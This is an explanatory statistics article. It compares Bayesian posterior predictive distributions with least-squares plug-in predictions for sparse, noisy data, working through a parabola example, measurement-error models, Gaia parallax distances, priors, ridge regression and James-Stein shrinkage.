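# Why full posterior predictions can outperform least-squares point estimates when data are sparse and noisy

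## Fitting a curve to a few noisy points: least squares and the posterior

Least squares, the standard method for fitting a curve to measurements, finds the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between curve and data. It gives one best value for each unknown number in the curve's formula. Bayesian inference instead assigns probabilities to the possible values of these unknowns given the data, so we can predict a new measurement by averaging over all of those values. The two methods usually give nearly the same prediction when there are many precise measurements, but their predictions can differ greatly when the measurements are few and noisy.

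Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805. Carl Friedrich Gauss published it in 1809 and said he had used it since 1795, a claim that Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, judges probably true but unproved. The Bayesian method goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, printed in 1763 after his death, and to a fuller treatment by Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. Its users called it "inverse probability", because it involves reasoning from data back to causes, until the middle of the twentieth century. *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (Fienberg, 2006) recounts how the present name took over.

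### Four points on a parabola

Jegminat, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian regression explains how human participants handle parameter uncertainty*, devised a problem small enough to work through by hand. They designed it for volunteers at a computer, whose answers were on the whole closer to the full Bayesian calculation than to any single fitted value, but it works equally well as a statistics problem.

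The task is to predict the height of a parabola at x = 2 from four noisy points. The parabola has the formula y = wx², so the only unknown is w, which sets how steeply the curve bends and whether it opens upwards or downwards. The points are at x = −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Each is off the curve by a random vertical error from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The experimenters used noise levels of σ = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.4.

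The experimenters drew w from a Gaussian centred on +1 half the time and from one centred on −1 the other half, each with standard deviation 0.1. The right answer at x = 2 is therefore nearly always within 0.8 of either +4 or −4. Nobody told the volunteers this, but they saw the true parabola after every attempt and could learn the pattern.

The dots are less informative about w than they look, because a parabola with w = 1 rises only 0.01 by x = 0.1 and 0.09 by x = 0.3, where the outer dots lie. The standard deviation of the noise is a third of that 0.09 rise at the lowest noise level, slightly more than the rise at the middle level, and more than four times the rise at the highest. The point to predict is also nearly seven times as far from x = 0 as the outermost dot.

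### The least-squares value and its standard error

Write the four measured heights as y₁ to y₄. For any candidate w, the sum of squared gaps is

S(w) = Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ²)²

where Σ means "add up over the four dots". The smallest value of S lies where its slope with respect to w is zero:

−2 Σ xᵢ² (yᵢ − w xᵢ²) = 0

Solving for w gives the least-squares estimate, which by convention wears a hat:

ŵ = Σ xᵢ² yᵢ / Σ xᵢ⁴

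The denominator depends only on the positions of the dots. It equals 0.0081 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0081 = 0.0164, and its small size causes most of the problems that follow.

Fitting a curve with several unknowns takes the same steps in matrix form. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian Linear Regression*, a chapter of course notes for physicists, derives the normal equation XᵀXβ = Xᵀy. Here β lists the unknowns, and X has one column for each of them. In the parabola problem, X has a single column containing the values of x². The method is called "linear" because the unknowns appear only to the first power, whatever function of x multiplies them.

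Suppose that w is really 1, that σ is 0.1, and that the four errors are −0.10, +0.05, +0.08 and −0.06. These errors are unremarkable, since none is bigger than one standard deviation. The dots are then at heights −0.01, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03. The numerator is 0.0033, so ŵ = 0.0033/0.0164 = 0.20, and the fitted parabola has a height of 0.80 at x = 2, where the true height is 4.

To see what went wrong, replace each yᵢ in the formula by its true height plus its error eᵢ:

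ŵ = w + Σ xᵢ² eᵢ / 0.0164

The errors average out to zero over many repetitions, so ŵ is right on average. But in any one repetition, an error in an outer dot shifts ŵ by 0.09/0.0164, or about five and a half, times its own size. The prediction at x = 2 is 4ŵ, so it shifts by four times as much as ŵ, and an error of 0.1 in one outer dot moves it by 2.2. The two inner dots have little effect because they contribute only about 1% of the 0.0164. Since the errors are independent, their contributions to the variance of ŵ add up to σ²/0.0164. The square root of this variance, σ/0.128, is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The standard error of the prediction at x = 2 is four times as large.

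| Noise σ | Standard error of ŵ | Standard error of the fitted height at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 12.5 |

The error of 3.2 in the invented case is about what one should expect at the middle noise level. At the highest level, the fit is close to worthless given that the plausible answers are +4 and −4, and it gets the direction of the parabola wrong more than a third of the time.

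Jegminat and colleagues give the general rule that uncertainty about the parameters matters most when the data are few compared with the number of parameters. Their own problem, with four measurements and one unknown, suggests that counting is too crude, because the position of the measurements matters as much as their number. One reading at x = 1 would fix w as precisely as 61 complete sets of these four measurements.

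Least squares also provides a standard error. In *Data analysis recipes*, a guide to fitting written mostly for astronomers, Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010) obtain the best-fitting values and their variances from the same matrix formula, so anyone who has computed the values has very nearly computed the variances. A competent user of least squares would report 0.80 ± 3.1 for the invented readings and would know not to trust the 0.80. The disagreement with the Bayesian method is about whether that user should then make predictions from one value of w or from the whole range.

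### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Why squares, and not absolute gaps or fourth powers? One answer starts from the errors. If they are Gaussian, the probability density of a reading yᵢ, for a given w, is

p(yᵢ | w) = (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(yᵢ − w xᵢ²)² / 2σ²)

where the upright bar means "given". If the errors are also independent, the density of all four readings together is the product of four such terms. Regarded as a function of w, with the readings held at the values that actually turned up, this product is the likelihood. Its logarithm is

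log p(D | w) = constant − S(w)/2σ²

with D standing for the data. The sum of squares enters with a minus sign, so the w that makes S smallest also makes the likelihood largest. Least squares and maximum likelihood are then the same method, and Hogg and colleagues call it a "miracle" of Gaussian errors that simple linear algebra is enough to find the answer.

The equivalence needs σ to be the same for every dot. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Bayesian regression* explain that when an instrument reports a different variance for each reading, each squared gap should be divided by its own variance, so that precise readings weigh more. The notes also say that least squares does not strictly require the Gaussian assumption. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, ŵ has the smallest variance among unbiased estimates that are linear in the data, as long as the errors are uncorrelated and have equal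 variance. The Gaussian assumption is still useful because it gives a likelihood for every value of w, not only the best value.

For the parabola the likelihood is itself a bell-shaped function of w:

p(D | w) ∝ exp(−0.0164 (w − ŵ)² / 2σ²)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to".) The posterior peaks at ŵ, and its width is the standard error. With the invented readings, the peak is at 0.20, but it is broad. The readings are only 1.7 times as probable under w = 0.20 as under w = 1, and only 1.9 times as probable under w = 1 as under w = −1, so all three parabolas are good explanations of the four readings.

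It is tempting to read this function as a list of how probable each w is. It isn't one. It gives the probability of the readings for each w, and the reverse question, how probable each w is given the readings, has no answer until someone specifies how probable the values were beforehand. That specification is the prior, written π(w). In the parabola problem it is the experimenters' two-humped recipe, half of it around +1 and half around −1. Bayes' theorem then combines the two:

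p(w | D) = p(D | w) π(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution of w after the readings. The denominator p(D) does not depend on w and only scales the total probability to one, so we can compute the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each w and then rescaling.

Bayes' theorem follows directly from the rules of probability, and nobody disputes it. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, using it to express beliefs rather than frequencies has been controversial. That controversy does not affect the parabola example, because the experimenters repeatedly drew w from the prior, so the prior describes actual frequencies. In most real problems, we do not know how the parameters were generated, so the parabola is in this respect a favorable test case for Bayesian methods.

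For the invented readings, the posterior has two narrow peaks, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The peak at w = 0.99 holds 66 per cent of the probability, and the peak at −0.98 holds 34 per cent. The readings changed this split from the prior's 50 to 50, but they barely moved the peaks, because the prior already placed w within about 0.1 of one centre or the other and the readings alone can only place it within 0.78. The least-squares value of 0.20, where the likelihood is highest, lies in a region with practically no posterior probability, eight prior standard deviations from the nearer centre.

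How strongly the posterior favours one group depends on the noise level. Suppose the four dots gave ŵ = 1 exactly. The posterior probability that w belongs to the upward-opening group would be nearly 100 per cent at σ = 0.03, 96 per cent at σ = 0.1, and 55 per cent at σ = 0.4, barely above the experimenters' 50 per cent prior. The least-squares estimate is the same in all three cases.

A prior can contain much less information than this. If it is flat, meaning that it gives equal density to every w over a very wide range, then multiplying by it leaves the shape of the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior is a bell curve centred on ŵ with the standard error as its standard deviation. In *Progression to the mean*, a paper on models that predict patients' risks, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) use this fact to interpret ordinary regression output in Bayesian terms, reading the usual confidence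 intervals as approximate statements about where the parameter probably lies. A flat prior is a convenient reference point because it isolates what a person gains from keeping the whole distribution without adding outside knowledge.

### One value or the whole distribution

A prediction concerns a new reading y at x = 2, and two things make that reading uncertain: the error in the new measurement, and ignorance of w. The posterior predictive distribution accounts for both:

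p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | w) p(w | D) dw

The integral is a weighted average of bell curves. Each possible w gives a bell curve for the new reading, centred on 4w with standard deviation σ and weighted by the posterior probability of that w. One can also simulate the average by repeatedly drawing a w from the posterior, computing 4w and adding a fresh random error. After many rounds, the results approximate the posterior predictive distribution. According to Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Laplace's 1774 memoir contains a calculation of this kind for a yes-or-no outcome.

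A plug-in prediction uses p(y | ŵ), treating a single estimate ŵ as the true value instead of averaging over the posterior. Statisticians also call this the "naive" or "estimative" method. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe it as the prevailing practice in healthcare, where a published equation with fixed coefficients turns a patient's characteristics into a single risk estimate.

With the invented readings, the plug-in prediction from least squares is a bell curve centred on 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under this prediction, a new reading would almost certainly fall between 0.6 and 1.0. Averaging over the posterior from a flat prior leaves the centre at 0.80 but widens the standard deviation to 3.1, so the central 95 per cent interval is about −5.3 to 6.9. Averaging over the posterior from the experimenters' own prior gives a 66 per cent chance of a reading near 3.9 and a 34 per cent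 chance of one near −3.9, give or take 0.4 in each case, with almost no chance of a reading in between. The actual new reading would be close to 4, which is 32 standard deviations from the centre of the plug-in prediction, about one from the centre of the flat-prior prediction, and well inside the larger peak of the prediction from the experimenters' prior.

The plug-in failure does not depend on the particular errors in the example. Over many repetitions, a nominal 95 per cent interval for the new reading at x = 2 would contain it about 5 per cent of the time. This holds at all three noise levels, because the standard error of the fitted height is always 31 times σ, while the plug-in interval allows only for σ. Tian and colleagues also attribute the general problem to neglected sampling error in the estimate, and note that under suitable conditions the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to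 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The example, with only four points bunched around the turning point, is far from the large-n case.

The interval can also be corrected without a prior. Adding the variance of the fitted height to the variance of the new measurement gives the same interval as the flat prior when σ is known. Non-Bayesian prediction intervals of this general sort go back at least to work by the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. The parabola example therefore shows two separate improvements over the plug-in prediction. The first is to account for the uncertainty in w, which widens the forecast and can also be done with standard errors. The second is to use the knowledge that w lies near +1 or −1, which moves the forecast to where the answers actually are and requires the prior. The first improvement does not change the central estimate in this problem, since both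 bell curves are centred at 0.80.

Plugging in the w at the taller posterior peak instead gives a prediction of 3.9, which is excellent in the invented case. But this prediction leaves out the 34 per cent chance that the parabola opens the other way, which anyone acting on the forecast would presumably want to know.

All of these figures are calculated with a known σ, and the balance between the two peaks is sensitive to its value. Jegminat and colleagues also considered a solver who must estimate σ from the scatter of the four dots around their best-fitting parabola. The invented readings lie close to that curve, so the estimate is 0.055, a little over half the true value. Using this estimate in the same calculation raises the probability of an upward-opening parabola from 66 to 89 per cent, although there are no new data to justify the extra confidence.

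## Describing the measurement error

The calculations for the parabola assumed independent, purely vertical Gaussian errors of equal size, with σ known. These assumptions are all part of the likelihood, so changing one changes the posterior even if the readings and the prior stay the same. Hogg and colleagues recommend writing down a generative model, which describes a process that could have produced the data and their errors, before fitting anything. This model determines the likelihood, leaving little to choose except the prior.

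### Readings of unequal precision

The mildest complication is an instrument that reports a different σᵢ for each reading. The log-likelihood is then a constant minus half of

χ² = Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ²)² / σᵢ²

(pronounced "chi-squared"). Minimizing χ² is called weighted least squares. For the parabola it gives

ŵ = (Σ xᵢ² yᵢ / σᵢ²) / (Σ xᵢ⁴ / σᵢ²)

Suppose the leftmost of the four dots had σ = 0.3 and the other three 0.1. With the same readings as before, ŵ moves from 0.20 to 0.45, because the leftmost dot, which happened to be much too low, now has a ninth of its former weight. Using the stated errors gives a standard error of 1.04, compared with 1.74 for an unweighted fit under the same conditions.

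Bower (2026), in *Bayesian Parameter Estimation I*, simulated ten points on a straight line with noise that grew from 0.1 at one end to 1.5 at the other, and sampled the posterior under flat priors. The posterior's peak agreed well with the weighted least-squares line, so the full posterior did not improve on the central value in this case.

### An unknown noise level

When nobody has stated σ, it becomes one more unknown. The likelihood of the four dots is then a function of two parameters:

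p(D | w, σ) ∝ σ⁻⁴ exp(−S(w)/2σ²)

A large σ makes big gaps between the dots and the curve more probable, but the factor σ⁻⁴ lowers the likelihood, because a wide bell curve is low everywhere. The two effects balance at σ² = S(ŵ)/4, which gives σ ≈ 0.055, the estimate that made the earlier solver overconfident. This estimate is predictably too small because the fitted curve bends towards the dots. The squared errors in the invented readings add up to 0.0225, but the squared gaps left after fitting add up to only 0.0120.

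The Bayesian treatment gives σ a prior and averages over it. A common choice is flat in the logarithm of σ, so that the range from 0.01 to 0.1 gets as much probability as the range from 0.1 to 1. The integral over σ then has a simple form:

p(D | w) ∝ S(w)⁻²

For the invented readings, S is 0.0225 at w = 1 and 0.0357 at w = −1. The squared ratio is about 2.5, so the probability that the parabola opens upwards is 72 per cent, which removes most of the false confidence. As a function of w, the expression is a Student t curve, a bell with heavier tails than a Gaussian, so intervals based on it are wider than those from a plugged-in σ.

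Outside knowledge about the noise helps as much as outside knowledge about w. If a solver knew that the experimenters used only the noise levels 0.03, 0.1 and 0.4, and thought them equally likely beforehand, then after seeing the four dots the solver would be 98 per cent sure that the level was 0.1, and the answer would return to 66 per cent.

### Outliers

Squaring the gaps gives distant points a lot of influence. Hogg and colleagues list twenty points with stated errors, four of which lie far from the line through the rest. Weighted least squares gives a slope of 2.24 ± 0.11 on the sixteen good points and 1.08 ± 0.08 on all twenty. Including the four bad points roughly halves the slope. The standard error shrinks even though the line fits worse, because its formula uses only the points' positions and stated errors.

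Astronomers often respond with "sigma clipping", which means deleting the points furthest from the line, refitting and repeating. Hogg and colleagues object that this is a procedure with no model behind it. Their alternative gives every point an unknown label, good or bad. Good points scatter around the line with their stated errors, and bad points come from a broad bell curve with its own centre Y and extra variance V. Twenty points have about a million possible sets of labels, but the sum over all of them factorizes, and each point ends up with the likelihood

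(1 − P) × (narrow bell around the line) + P × (broad bell around Y)

where P is the probability that a point is bad. P, Y and V are themselves unknown, so they need priors, and the posterior for the slope averages over them.

Suppose that P is 0.1 and that the broad bell is ten times as wide as the narrow one and, for simplicity, centred on the line. Under a purely Gaussian likelihood, a point five standard deviations from the line lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5 compared with a point on it, and a point ten standard deviations away lowers it by 50. Under the mixture, the reductions are 4.6 and 5.0. Moving the line towards a very distant point therefore barely raises the likelihood, so the good points determine the slope. Nobody has to decide in advance which points are bad, and the posterior gives the probability that each one is. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods for Bayesian Data Analysis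 in Astronomy* (2017) uses a simulation with a known answer and 50 points, a fifth of them outliers. The line fitted without an outlier term describes the good points poorly.

A heavy-tailed likelihood such as the Student t is a simpler remedy with a similar effect. It comes from averaging over σ as above, but separately for each reading, as if each had its own unknown precision. With four degrees of freedom (the number that sets how heavy the tails are), the two penalties are about 5 and 8.

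Both remedies depend on roughly correct error bars. Hogg and colleagues halved the stated errors of their sixteen good points and refitted the mixture. Many good points then looked like outliers, so the posterior for the line split into several peaks, whereas the ordinary standard error would have halved.

### Errors in x

Often the horizontal positions are measurements too. Let the true relation be y = βξ, where ξ is the true position, and let the recorded position be x = ξ + δ, with δ a random error unrelated to ξ and to the error in y. With both variables centred on zero, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The error δ has no connection with y, so it leaves the covariance at β var(ξ). But it does add to the spread of the recorded positions, whose variance is var(ξ) + var(δ). Dividing one by the other gives

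least-squares slope = β × var(ξ) / (var(ξ) + var(δ))

The fraction is always below one, so the fitted line is too flat.

For example, let β be 2, and let two points have true position −2 and two have true position 2. With no vertical error, their heights are −4, −4, 4 and 4. If the position errors in each pair are −1 and +1, the recorded positions are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The products of recorded position and height sum to 32 and the squared recorded positions sum to 20, so the fitted slope is 32/20 = 1.6 instead of 2. The formula gives the same slope, 2 × 4/5 = 1.6, because var(ξ) is 4 and var(δ) is 1.

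Collecting more data does not help, because the fraction depends on the size of the position error relative to the spread of the true positions, not on the number of points. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a factor of 0.99 when this ratio is 0.1 and 0.92 when it is 0.3, so small errors are fairly harmless. According to *Measurement Error Models in Astronomy* (2011), position errors also make the computed uncertainty of the slope too small, whereas errors in y alone leave the slope unbiased however large they are.

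The repair treats each true position as an unknown. Suppose that the true positions come from a Gaussian with unknown variance τ², that the position errors have known variance 1, and that the vertical errors have unknown variance σ². Averaging over the true position of a point leaves a joint Gaussian distribution for its recorded position and height, with

- variance of x: τ² + 1
- covariance of x and y: βτ²
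- variance of y: β²τ² + σ²

In the four-point case, the observed values are 5, 8 and 16. The first line gives τ² = 4, the second gives β = 2, and the third gives σ² = 0. The likelihood peaks at the true slope, but with only four points the posterior around it is broad. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) describes a Bayesian method for errors in both variables. *A Bayesian approach to linear regression in astronomy* (2015) also puts unobservable true values exactly on a line, then adds measurement error and intrinsic scatter, the real differences between objects that would remain with perfect instruments.

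How much averaging over the true positions helps depends on the distribution assumed for them. If every true position gets its own flat prior, and the vertical error is again zero, the likelihood in the four-point case peaks at 1.66, hardly better than least squares. The correction requires learning how widely the true positions are spread. It also requires outside knowledge of the position error, since a variance of 5 could otherwise be any mixture of real spread and error.

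The flattened slope of 1.6 is the right multiplier for predicting the height of a new point if its position will be measured just as badly and the true positions are Gaussian. A recorded position of 3 most likely belongs to a true position nearer the middle, 2.4 on average. The slope of 2 describes how y changes with the true position.

### Distance from a noisy parallax

In astronomy the difficulty can arise with a single measurement. A nearby star appears to shift slightly against the distant background as the Earth orbits the Sun. The size of this shift is the star's parallax, ϖ, and the star's distance r is 1/ϖ. A parallax of one milliarcsecond (mas) corresponds to a distance of one kiloparsec (kpc), about 3,260 light years. The Gaia satellite has measured parallaxes for more than a billion stars.

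Bailer-Jones (2015), in *Estimating distances from parallaxes*, starts from a Gaussian likelihood:

p(ϖ | r) ∝ exp(−(ϖ − 1/r)² / 2σ²)

This is a bell curve in the parallax ϖ but not in the distance r. A parallax of 0.1 ± 0.02 arcseconds puts a star at 10 parsecs. Raising the parallax by two standard deviations reduces the distance to 7.1 parsecs, and lowering it by two increases the distance to 16.7 parsecs, so a symmetric "plus or minus" on the distance is misleading even at a fractional error of 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, lowering the parallax by two standard deviations makes it zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance.

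Measured parallaxes can also be negative. *Gaia Data Release 2* (Luri, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains that a parallax comes from a least-squares fit to many recorded positions of a star over time. If the noise is much larger than the true motion, the best-fitting path may have the star going round the wrong way, which gives a negative parallax. This is still a valid measurement, but its reciprocal is a negative distance.

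Bailer-Jones tested inversion by simulating a million stars at each error level and discarding the non-positive parallaxes. The scatter of the inverted distances grew steadily until the error reached about 22 per cent of the true parallax, then jumped because a few parallaxes fell just above zero and had enormous reciprocals. The reciprocal of a Gaussian quantity has no finite average at any error level, but when the error is small, values near zero are too rare to appear in practice. At 22 per cent, zero is about four and a half standard deviations below the true parallax, and roughly three readings in a million are negative.

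The limit therefore depends on how much bias one will tolerate. Bailer-Jones puts it at about 20 per cent, while Luri and colleagues report that the bias becomes significant above 10 per cent. *A catalog of known Galactic K-M stars of class I* (2019) relies on inverted and posterior distances being essentially the same below 25 per cent. Before the first Gaia catalogue appeared, Bailer-Jones expected only about a fifth of its stars to have errors below 20 per cent.

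A flat prior on distance does not rescue the estimate. As r grows, 1/r approaches zero and the likelihood levels off at a positive value, so the area under the curve is infinite and no posterior exists. Bailer-Jones's preferred simple prior is

π(r) ∝ r² exp(−r/L)

The factor r² accounts for the larger volume of more distant shells of space, and the exponential makes the density of stars fall off over a length scale L. The table applies this prior with L = 1 kpc to three measurements. The middle one is the example star from *Estimating distances from parallaxes. VII* (Bailer-Jones, 2026).

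| Measured parallax (mas) | Inverted distance (kpc) | Posterior peak (kpc) | Central 90 per cent of the posterior (kpc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 ± 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 to 1.10 |
| 0.15 ± 0.15 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| −0.15 ± 0.15 | −6.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 to 9.4 |
| none (prior alone) | – | 2.0 | 0.8 to 6.3 |

The prior makes almost no difference for the precisely measured star. The two poor measurements are still informative, mainly because they rule out short distances, and the negative one raises the probability that its star is far away. The upper ends of their intervals depend heavily on the prior.

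Discarding negative parallaxes can introduce a large bias. Luri and colleagues illustrate this with quasars, which are so remote that their true parallaxes are practically zero. The average measured parallax of about half a million quasars is close to zero, but keeping only the positive values raises it to about 0.8 mas, which would put the quasars inside our own galaxy.

The posterior can be biased too. In Bailer-Jones's simulations, its peak was almost unbiased when the stars really followed the prior, but it overestimated distances when the prior extended much further than the stars did and underestimated them when the stars extended much further than the prior. *SpecDis* (2025), a catalogue of four million stars, reports such underestimates in real data. Published posterior distances based on parallax and motion were too small for remote stars in the galaxy's halo, while the raw parallaxes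 scattered widely without significant bias. *SpecDis* therefore trained its distance model on the parallaxes themselves, since their random errors should largely cancel. This is a good reason not to convert each star's parallax to a distance separately when the aim is to learn about many stars together. *A comprehensive Gaia DR3 study of the open cluster NGC 6134* (2026) also treats the parallax as the observed quantity. It draws true distances from a model of the cluster and compares the parallaxes they imply with the measured ones.

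Astronomers also disagree about the distance-squared factor, r². *Computing magnitudes, colours, distances, and absolute magnitudes at any signal-to-noise level* (Weiler, 2025) relies on the true distance not being negative, and Weiler objects to the r² factor in lecture slides. *Towards breaking the degeneracy between stellar ages and unresolved multiplicity* (2026) adopts the correction and finds that its effect is about 1 per cent for stars with spectra, but much more visible for stars with poor parallaxes and no spectra. More data per star would make such disputes less important. Bailer-Jones's 2026 paper adds each star's motion across the sky, which is often still well measured at distances where the parallax gives little information, and combines it with knowledge of how fast stars usually travel.

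### Signs that the noise model is wrong

The usual first check is to plot the residuals, the gaps between the readings and the fitted curve. If the errors have a constant size, the residuals form an even band with no pattern. A band that widens to one side suggests unequal errors, one or two huge gaps suggest outliers, and long runs above and then below zero suggest correlated errors or the wrong curve.

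This check can miss errors in x. If the true positions and the errors are all Gaussian, the residuals around the flattened line show no pattern, and the only clue is that they are too large. In the four-point case, the heights had no error, yet the residuals are 0.8 and 2.4 in size.

Comparing the scatter with the stated errors is therefore a separate test. If the noise model is right, the smallest χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings minus the number of fitted parameters. For the sixteen good points of Hogg and colleagues, it is 18.7 with 14 degrees of freedom, about as expected. For all twenty points, it is 290 with 18 degrees of freedom, far higher than expected.

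*Fitting a Straight Line to Data*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, fits a line to the masses and rotation speeds of ten galaxies, both on logarithmic scales, and ignores the errors in speed. χ² is 25.9 with 8 degrees of freedom, and a value that high should occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The notes suggest the neglected speed errors as a likely cause, but these explain only part of the excess. Including them without refitting the line lowers χ² to about 18, and a value that high would still occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

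A common response is to multiply all the error bars by whatever factor makes χ² acceptable. The University of Maryland notes call this an unjustified hack, because nothing shows that all the errors are too small by the same factor. Another is to add an intrinsic scatter, whose variance adds to that of the measurement error. This is a real model, and the size of the scatter can be one more unknown in the posterior, but like rescaling, it may hide the fact that the curve is wrong. Hogg and colleagues also suggest refitting the line to many random resamples of the data and comparing the variation in the slope with its standard error. If the two clearly differ, either the model or the stated errors are wrong.

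The most direct test of stated errors uses objects whose true value is known. For Gaia's second catalogue, Luri and colleagues report that quasar parallaxes scattered 8 per cent more than expected from their stated errors, and that the stated errors of bright stars were too small by up to 30 per cent. The software described in *GetGaia 2.0* (2026) multiplies the errors in the third catalogue by 1.05 or 1.22, depending on how the Gaia team fitted the star. It has no factors yet for the fourth catalogue, which *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (Max Planck Institute for Astronomy, 2026) says came out on 2 December 2026.

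Four dots on a parabola allow only a crude version of these tests. The invented readings scatter too much for a σ of 0.03 to be plausible (χ² = 13.4 with three degrees of freedom) and too little for a σ of 0.4 (χ² = 0.08). But any σ from about 0.04 to 0.23 passes at the usual 5 per cent level, and as σ increases over that range, the probability that the parabola opens upwards falls from 98 to 53 per cent.

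## Choosing a prior when there are too few data to correct it

Four data points leave both w and σ uncertain, so the choice of prior can make a prediction much better or much worse. With many precise readings, a poor prior does little harm because the likelihood outweighs it. For one unknown with Gaussian errors, a short formula gives how wrong the prior can be before least squares becomes the better choice.

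### Shrinkage and its break-even point

Let μ be an unknown mean and y its least-squares estimate, with variance v. For the parabola, μ is w and v is σ²/0.0164. Suppose that the prior is a Gaussian with centre m and variance t². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

−(y − μ)²/2v − (μ − m)²/2t²

This is again the logarithm of a bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the slope is zero, at (y − μ)/v = (μ − m)/t². Solving for μ gives

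posterior mean = (1 − B) y + B m, with B = v/(v + t²)

B, the weight on the prior, is close to one when the noise in the data is much larger than the spread of the prior, and close to zero when it is much smaller. The estimate moves from y towards m, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Shrinkage makes the estimate less variable but biases it towards m. Suppose that the true mean lies a distance d from m. The error of the posterior mean then has a random part, (1 − B) times the error in y, and a fixed part of size Bd. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the expected squared error is

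(1 − B)² v + B² d²

The expected squared error of least squares is v. Shrinkage does better when B²d² is less than v − (1 − B)²v, which equals vB(2 − B). Dividing by B² and substituting for B leaves

d² < v + 2t²

For a prior with t = 0.5, the break-even distance is 1.22 when v = 1 and 0.71 when v = 0.01, so a worse prior can still beat least squares when the data are noisier. The table shows the expected squared error of the posterior mean as a multiple of the least-squares error.

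| Distance d of the truth from the prior's centre | Noisy data (v = 1) | Precise data (v = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.52 |

The choice of prior also matters much more when the data are noisy. Precise data limit how much any prior can help or hurt, but with v = 1 the prior gets 80 per cent of the weight. A good guess then removes nearly all of the error, while a guess that is wrong by 2 multiplies an already large error by 2.6.

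As an extreme example, a solver of the parabola problem might be sure that every parabola opens upwards and use only the half of the experimenters' recipe centred on +1, with standard deviation 0.1. When the true w is −1, this prior is wrong by 2, so d² is 4. At the highest noise level, v is 9.8 and the solver still beats least squares on average. The solver misses the height at x = 2 by 8 every time, but the typical least-squares miss is 12.5. At the middle noise level, v is 0.61 and the same prior gives a squared error about six times that of least squares.

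By the same formula, a wide enough prior guards against a bad guess. If t is at least 0.71 times d, then 2t² is at least d², and shrinkage beats least squares on average however precise the data are. The best width is t = d, so a prior should be about as wide as the error one expects in its centre. The danger is a narrow prior in the wrong place, which people tend to produce. *Prior sensitivity analysis in default Bayesian structural equation modeling* (Van Erp, Mulder and Oberski, 2018) cites earlier research in which even experts were often mistaken and overstated their certainty.

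### Ridge regression as a Bayesian estimate

Much of this gain is available without computing a posterior distribution. Take a regression with several coefficients βⱼ, and give each an independent Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance t². Apart from a constant, the log-posterior is

−S(β)/2σ² − Σ βⱼ²/2t²

Multiplying by −2σ² turns the search for its peak into the problem of minimizing

S(β) + λ Σ βⱼ², with λ = σ²/t²

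This is ridge regression, which textbooks usually present as least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The normal equation becomes (XᵀX + λI)β = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Many users never mention a prior and choose λ by testing how well different values predict held-out data.

The posterior here is Gaussian, so the ridge estimate is both its mean and its mode. Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch (2021) explain in *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that maximizing the log-likelihood with the log-prior added as a penalty gives the posterior mode. The mean, median and mode coincide when the estimate and the prior are both Gaussian, but can differ otherwise. In simulations of models that explain test scores by unobserved traits, Lüdtke and colleagues found that the posterior mean often estimated the correlation between traits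 more accurately than the mode.

For the parabola, a solver who knows only that w is unlikely to be much larger than 1 in either direction might choose a prior centred on zero with t = 1. At σ = 0.1 this gives λ = 0.01, and the invented readings give

0.0033/(0.0164 + 0.01) = 0.125

The least-squares value was 0.20, so the predicted height at x = 2 falls from 0.80 to 0.50, further from the true height of 4. Shrinkage made this answer worse because the errors had already pushed the estimate towards zero. But over many repetitions with w at +1 or −1, the same penalty lowers the expected squared error by 38 per cent.

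The ridge estimate is still a single value. The posterior it comes from has a standard deviation of 0.62 in w, or 2.5 in the height at x = 2, and a plug-in prediction ignores this uncertainty, just as it did with least squares. A ridge penalty also cannot encode the knowledge that w is near +1 or −1 and almost never near zero. A fair test of averaging over the posterior should include a comparison with ridge regression, because comparing only with plain least squares would attribute gains from shrinkage to averaging.

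### Three or more means at once

The break-even formula makes shrinkage look like a bet on the prior's centre, which pays only if the truth is close enough. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that with three or more unknown means there is a way to shrink that wins wherever the truth lies. Suppose that there are p means, each with one independent Gaussian estimate yᵢ of variance v. Stein and Willard James published this estimator in 1961:

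θ̂ᵢ = (1 − (p − 2)v / Σ yⱼ²) yᵢ

When p is at least three, its expected total squared error is below the least-squares value of pv for every possible set of true means. George, Liang and Xu (2006) note in *Improved Minimax Predictive Densities Under Kullback-Leibler Loss* that with one or two means, no estimator does at least as well as least squares for every set of true means and better for some.

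The formula is ordinary shrinkage towards zero with the weight B estimated from the data. If the true means scattered around zero with variance t², the estimates would scatter with variance v + t². (p − 2)/Σyⱼ² would then average exactly 1/(v + t²), so multiplying it by v gives an estimate of B. If the true means are far from zero, the sum of squares is large and the estimator hardly shrinks at all, a safeguard that a prior with a fixed width lacks.

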